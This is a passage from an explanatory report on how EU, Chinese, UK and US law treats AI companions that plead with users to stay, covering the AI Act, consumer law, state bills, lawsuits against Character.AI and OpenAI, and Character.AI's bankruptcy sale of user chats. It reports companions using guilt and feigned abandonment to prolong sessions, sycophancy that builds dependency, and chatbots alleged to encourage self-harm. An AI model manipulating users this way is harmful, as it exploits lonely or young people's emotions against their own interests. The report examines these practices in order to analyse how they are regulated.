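Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is a general ban on manipulative AI. It covers users of any age, but only if every one of its elements is present:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
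3. They cause someone to take a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A plea to stay could meet the first element, although a company might dispute "purposefully" if the plea came from training. The Act's recitals state that a company need not intend the harm. The second and fourth elements are harder to meet. In the farewell experiment, the emotional neglect line kept people an average of 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. This is weak evidence of an impaired decision and no evidence of significant harm.

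Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Loneliness alone isn't on that list. The ban could cover appeals to a 15-year-old, but only if the harm is significant. The recitals include harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could point to months of nightly appeals instead of one message.

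Since August 2026, Article 50 has also required companies to tell people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. As in New York, this requirement does not restrict what the companion says after the notice.

Older consumer law may be a better fit for adults. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans aggressive practices, including undue influence that significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice and leads to a "transactional decision" the consumer would not otherwise have taken. The directive doesn't require significant harm. The European Commission's 2021 guidance treats continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision. Staying in a chat could plausibly count too.

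Whether a practice is aggressive under the directive depends partly on whether the company knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A recent death that a user has told a companion about may be such a misfortune. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including persistent, unwanted sales approaches by email or other remote media, and telling consumers that the seller's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. "I'll stop existing if you cancel" closely resembles the livelihood appeal, but the ban may not literally apply because a chatbot has no livelihood.

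The Digital Fairness Act could close some of these gaps, but it is not law. The Commission held a public consultation in 2025 on subjects including dark patterns and addictive design, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, Parliament also called for a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent.

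### China and the United Kingdom

China has written the most direct rule on letting users leave. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on AI that simulates human personality and interacts with users emotionally. The draft required emotional companions to make it easy to leave and prohibited them from obstructing users who tried. If a user asked to leave by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service had to stop promptly. The draft also required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and prohibited companies from designing companions with the goal of making users dependent on them.

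China's final measures appear to have been in force since July 2026. If they keep the draft's exit rule, adults there have a clearer right to leave a conversation without interruption than adults in the United States or Europe. The strength of that right would still depend heavily on whether an ordinary "I have to go" counts as asking to leave.

The UK has no statute aimed at retention appeals. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services on which users can encounter content from other users, which can include characters that users write and share, but it may not cover a private chat with a company's own companion. The government said in early 2026 that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but this would not restrict pleas to stay, which are not illegal content. The closest UK rule is probably the ban on aggressive commercial practices in the Digital Markets,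 Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which resembles the EU directive.

### One plea and two users

Suppose a user says goodbye and the companion answers, "Please don't leave, I need you." The table shows which rules would reach this message once they are in force:

| Rule | Sent to an adult | Sent to a 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| New York's law and California's SB 243 | No | No |
| Washington's HB 2225 | No | Yes, if the company knows the user's age or directs the chatbot at minors |
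| Connecticut's SB 5 | No | Yes, if the company has reason to believe the user is a minor and the plea is "intended to extend interaction" |
| Adam's Law | Only if the company gives everyone the children's protections | Yes |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Possibly, as part of a harmful pattern | Possibly, with a stronger case |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Unlikely for one message | Unlikely for one message, possible for a pattern |
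| EU and UK consumer law | Possibly, especially during cancellation | Possibly, with a stronger case |
| China's measures, if they follow the draft | Probably | Probably |

Even if a law covers retention appeals, not every appeal violates it. Washington and California require reasonable measures, and Connecticut requires measures that meet or exceed industry standards. A company that tests its companion with hundreds of goodbyes and fixes the problems it finds may have complied even if the companion later makes an appeal. Connecticut's standard is also only as strict as industry practice, and five of the six companion apps in the 2025 audit made farewell appeals.

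A proposal that JCOTS has put to Virginia's legislature could give adults more protection. It would give all users a "friction-free exit" by prohibiting manipulative features that make it harder to leave a chat or delete an account than to stay. JCOTS also suggests break reminders every two hours for everyone and settings that let users choose whether a chatbot asks follow-up questions.

### What notices and reminders change

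Disclosure can have a large effect when it gives people new information. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues described a field experiment in which a chatbot made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was not human, purchases fell by almost 80%.

Companion users usually know already that they are talking to an AI. People in the first loneliness experiment felt relief after talking to Jessie although they knew it was a chatbot. Participants in the farewell experiment seem to have known this too, and the appeals still kept them in the conversation longer. A notice that the companion is an AI may protect someone who is confused about this, but there is little reason to expect it to stop appeals from working on everyone else.

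Gambling research gives some idea of how well break reminders work. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths (2015) studied a pop-up that an online casino showed after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. A plain message led 0.67% of players to stop, and a longer one that also described how other people play and corrected common false beliefs led 1.39% to stop. People absorbed in a conversation might respond differently, but a company could comply with SB 243 even if almost nobody obeyed its reminders.

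Most use is also too short to trigger a three-hour reminder. Participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average. A teenager who chats for 50 minutes each time before school, after school and at bedtime would never see the reminder, because each session starts a new count. The two-hour daily limit in Adam's Law would apply, because it covers the total time across sessions.

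Specific, well-timed warnings look more promising. In the AI Watchdog experiment, a dismissible warning during the chat made people less likely to go along with the chatbot's steering, while a briefing beforehand had no statistically significant effect. A label on the message itself, such as "This character does not need you to stay", would resemble that warning more than an hourly notice does. None of the state laws requires such a label, and the experiment did not involve AI companions.

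### The case against these laws

Critics object first to vague wording. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in its comment *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) that the bill would make compliance "a guessing game", and asked for objective, testable requirements based on concrete product features. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Connecticut does not define "inappropriate emotional dependence". A cautious company might respond by making its companion cold to everyone who could be a minor.

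This objection is strong against terms such as "excessive praise" but much weaker against the rules on goodbyes, because an auditor can say goodbye 200 times and count the replies that claim loneliness or guilt. Push notifications and session limits are even easier to check, so the default settings in Adam's Law largely meet the Reason Foundation's own standard.

Age checks are a more serious drawback. The Reason Foundation argues that special duties towards minors push companies to verify everyone's age, and California now makes companies choose between checking ages and treating all users as children. Adults may then have to prove their age to an app that stores their private conversations. California's proposed rules would allow methods that confirm a user's age without revealing anything else, which would reduce the privacy risk if companies adopt them.

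Some of the rules could remove comforting messages along with the pressure to stay or return. Under Adam's Law, a companion may not claim to be capable of emotion, so even "I loved hearing about your trip, sleep well" might violate the law if a child reads it. The ban on encouraging reliance for emotional support could make a company nervous about letting its companion comfort a lonely teenager at all. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have raised a similar concern about reminders, arguing that repeatedly telling distressed people that their confidant is not human could make them feel worse.

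A more general objection is that these laws let the state decide what a good relationship with a machine looks like. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from a privacy professionals' association, observes that these bills in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness". Even for adults, where the objection is stronger, it counts against a total ban on characters that urge users to stay, but not against turning that behaviour off by default and letting adults turn it back on.

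Lawmakers acted before anyone had shown that retention appeals cause lasting harm. JCOTS accepts that there is little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but argues from the history of social media that waiting for proof can take too long. This argument is easier to accept for a rule that takes little away from users, such as a ban on feigned abandonment, than for one that removes a companion's memory or limits how long a teenager can talk to it. California's main duties start six months after the rules in Washington and Connecticut, so researchers could compare what companions say to minors, and how those minors are doing, before and after each law takes effect.

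## What have regulators and lawsuits established?

No court or agency appears to have ruled that a company broke the law because its AI companion urged someone to stay or return. The most relevant lawsuits have been settled or are still undecided. Italy fined Replika's maker, but over personal data and age checks.

Six actions bear on design for continued use or emotional dependence:

| Action | What it says about attachment or continued use | Outcome by early December 2026 |
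|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) | A manipulative chatbot drew a 14-year-old into a harmful relationship | Settled without a finding |
| Complaint to the FTC about Replika (January 2025) | The app is designed to make users dependent | No known enforcement |
| Italy's fine on Replika's maker (April 2025) | Nothing | €5 million fine |
| FTC inquiry into companion chatbots (September 2025) | Asks how companies make money from engagement | No known findings |
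| Kentucky's suit against Character.AI (January 2026) | The company put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing | No known ruling |
| Eight states' suits against OpenAI (October 2026) | Flattery and imitated emotion build dependency | Pending |

### Replika and the FTC's inquiry

In January 2025, three advocacy groups (Tech Justice Law Project, Young People's Alliance and Encode) asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They alleged that its advertising used fake testimonials and misrepresented research, and that its characters sent intimate messages early on to get new users attached. The "I miss you" that Claire Boine received two minutes after downloading the app fits that description. But anyone can file a complaint with the FTC, so the filing doesn't show that the allegations are true.

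The FTC's own inquiry, which began that September, is a study and also not an accusation. The agency ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information, but did not send an order to Luka, which makes Replika. It asked the companies how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children. Their answers could include internal data that outside researchers lack.

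Of the two regulators, only Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has reached a decision. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It later fined the company €5 million on narrower grounds. At the time of the order, Luka had no valid legal basis for processing the data, an inadequate privacy policy and no system for checking ages. The fine can therefore be a misleading precedent, because a companion that pleaded with adults every night could have passed the same tests if its legal basis, privacy policy and age checks were in order.

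### What the lawsuits allege, and what their documents add

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, her complaint describes an emotionally manipulative chatbot that drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. It quotes a message from shortly before his death in which a character asked him to return: "come home to me as soon as possible." The central question in the case was whether the company was responsible for his death.

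That case will not produce an answer. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired its founders, settled with Garcia in January 2026, and Jones reports that the case was dismissed in October. Dupré (2026) notes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI also settled other suits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. A settlement can reflect the cost and publicity of a trial as much as the strength of the claims.

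Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI and its founders the same month. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) lists five counts, including deceptive claims about safety and the exploitation of children's data. The state wants $2,000 for each wilful violation, the company's profits from the alleged practices and an order to stop them.

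Kentucky alleges in its suit that Character.AI's products entice children in a way that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". The original filing blacked out many details, but in October 2026 the state filed an unredacted version, which Horwitz (2026) describes in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. The previously redacted passages quote chatbots insulting a user's appearance, recommending starvation and encouraging self-harm. They also include a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre that a chatbot had become aggressive.

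The email is evidence that the company received such a complaint, but not of what it did next. The circumstances of the quoted chats are unclear, so it's impossible to tell how much prompting those replies took. None of the passages Horwitz reports is an instruction to keep users talking or a test of how well pleading works. The passages are stronger evidence that the product was unsafe than that the company designed it to keep children using it.

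The suits against OpenAI make a more explicit claim about engagement. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate complaints that share lawyers and long identical passages. The main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also allege that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency, citing the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence.

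OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update helps the states show that the behaviour occurred. It is weaker evidence of a plan to increase engagement, because OpenAI described the behaviour as unintended. The eight complaints share the same text, so they represent one argument made in eight courts rather than eight independent investigations, although judges may well respond to it differently.

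Bernard and Hendrix compare the claims to those that states brought against Meta over social media, which led to a settlement in August 2026. That history may explain why attorneys general see engagement as a promising target, but it doesn't establish that the same legal theory works for a chatbot.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells what it owns. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits. Governments can usually continue consumer protection cases, but they have to collect any money through the bankruptcy like other creditors.

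Character.AI sold its assets in two parts. Disney offered $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology. The rest included the app, the brand, the AI models and the users' accounts. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated the day before, was chosen as the opening bidder for that part, and its $10 million offer set the minimum for an auction. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Dupré reports that the judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

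The main dispute became the planned sale of private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says the chats cover subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and internet address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user.

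The attorneys general had three main complaints about the terms:

- The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.
- It could pass the data on to someone else without telling users.
- Character.AI had told users that it would not sell their personal information.

The contract largely confirms the first of these. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the version signed on November 16 included promises by Character.AI about consent and age checks that expired when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that date. The contract also required a court order that let the chats move "without requiring any further consent" and protected the buyer from claims over users' earlier conversations.

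Character.AI replied after the auction that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (The Character.AI Team, 2026), the company said that the data would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that the buyer was committed to high privacy and safety standards. Both sides may be right, because the buyer may intend only to run the app even though the November contract would have let it do more.

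The company also announced that it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. This meets one of the states' most important demands but leaves gaps. Until late 2025 the app relied on the birth date users typed in, according to Kentucky's complaint, so some children's accounts are probably listed as belonging to adults. Someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18 is no longer an under-18 user, although the states specifically objected to selling chats that people wrote as minors. The sale also includes the AI models, which may have learned from children's conversations.

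Jones argues that the court should find out how the models were built before it lets the company sell them. He cites two FTC orders that required companies to destroy models as well as the data behind them. One was against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected children's data through a diet app, and the other was against the photo app Everalbum. Both companies agreed to the orders in settlements, so the orders show that a regulator can obtain this remedy but don't require a bankruptcy judge to impose it.

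Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence at the original $20 million. Both sales need the court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8. If the court approves them, the company expects to close around December 31. The new limits in Washington, Oregon and Connecticut begin on January 1.

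Character.AI voluntarily removed open-ended chats for minors in November 2025. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that a buyer could reverse this change. It also says that the states' investigation had identified "potential" consumer protection and privacy violations, which is a weaker claim than a finding that the company broke the law.

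### What the auction suggests about relationship data

The auction did not price the chats separately, but the winning bid of $32 million gives a rough upper limit on their value. Excluding accounts registered to minors, there are about 19 million US accounts, so the limit is about $1.70 per account. The actual value would be lower because the bid also paid for the brand, the app and the models. Counting users outside the United States would lower the figure further.

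That is a very low price for what may be years of someone's confidences, but it is weak evidence that such data has little value to a healthy company. The sale was forced, many of the accounts may be inactive, and each active one costs money to run. The buyer also faced 42 hostile attorneys general.

The terms are more informative than the price because the buyer would not close without permission to take the chats, which suggests that it considered them important to the business. Character.AI's explanation suggests that this is because users don't want to return to a character that has forgotten everything. Chat histories therefore help retain users even if nobody reads them or sells them to advertisers.

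They could also be used more aggressively. The November terms would not have stopped a new owner from having characters write to lapsed users about things those users had confided years earlier. There is no evidence that Smirks and Pangs plans to do this. But users who would never have shared those details with an investment firm had no say in the matter, and a character may have encouraged them to share. In a test by two consumer groups that Jones describes, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the tester told it "stays just between you and me".

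The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, has appointed a privacy ombudsman, and the company dropped minors' accounts from the sale after the states objected. Given these steps, Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), went a little too far for this case when she described bankruptcy as a way for companies to get out of all their privacy obligations free of charge, as reported in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. But adults' protection still depends largely on what the judge writes into the sale order.

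### Is a plea to stay protected speech?

Character Technologies' main defence against Garcia was the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or punish speech. The company compared its chats to songs and games. Courts had dismissed earlier suits that blamed songs and games for suicides.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, so it could have raised the defence again later in the case.

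The disagreement is partly about whether the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. If it protects only speakers, a sentence that no person chose to say has a weak claim to protection. If it also protects listeners, the sentence's origin matters less, and a user who enjoys a possessive character has an interest in hearing it plead. Conway left that question open. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeals court will review it because the case settled.

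She also allowed product liability claims, but only over defects in the app's design, not over the ideas expressed in its conversations. Retention appeals are hard to classify under that distinction. A missing age check or a default that turns on notifications is clearly design. "Please don't leave" looks more like expression, though a plaintiff could argue that the defect is the training that rewarded it.

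In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees many of the federal lawsuits over social media addiction, ruled on a claim that platforms timed and clustered notifications to increase addictive use. She treated the timing of the platforms' own notifications as speech and held that the First Amendment barred that part of the claim. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and over making accounts hard to delete. By that reasoning, a company might have a better defence for a companion's daily "I miss you" message than for an obstructive cancellation page.

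### Immunity, user choice and causation

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of content that someone else provided. Character.AI did not raise this defence in its motion to dismiss the Garcia case, so Conway did not rule on it. The defence would be weak for Replika, whose own system writes the character's replies. A marketplace for user-made characters could argue that another user created the possessive character, but that user usually wrote only a description, and the company's model wrote the messages urging people to stay.

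Courts have also limited Section 230 in cases about design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling, because their claim concerned the product rather than another user's posts. Courts would probably treat a claim that a companion app is built to urge users to stay when they say goodbye the same way.

Companies can also argue that users choose how they use a chatbot. OpenAI did so in 2025 in its answer to the lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, whose death later gave California's new law its name, saying that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. The Garcia ruling did not decide how far a user's own choices reduce a company's responsibility. The argument is more persuasive for an adult who selected a jealous character than for a child whose age the app never checked.

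Causation may be the hardest part for families to prove. OpenAI said that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents allege that it deepened his isolation and his dependence on it. Both accounts could be partly true, and a jury would have to decide what would have happened without the chatbot.

Judge Conway ruled that Garcia had alleged enough to pursue a negligence claim, but judges at that stage assume the facts in the complaint are true. No court appears to have reached a final judgment on whether a companion's efforts to keep someone talking caused a death.

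Consumer protection laws often let a state attorney general win penalties by showing that a company's practice was unfair or misleading, without proving that it injured a particular person. A state could bring a case about companions that urge users to stay when they say goodbye, using a few hundred recorded goodbyes and evidence of what the company told its users.
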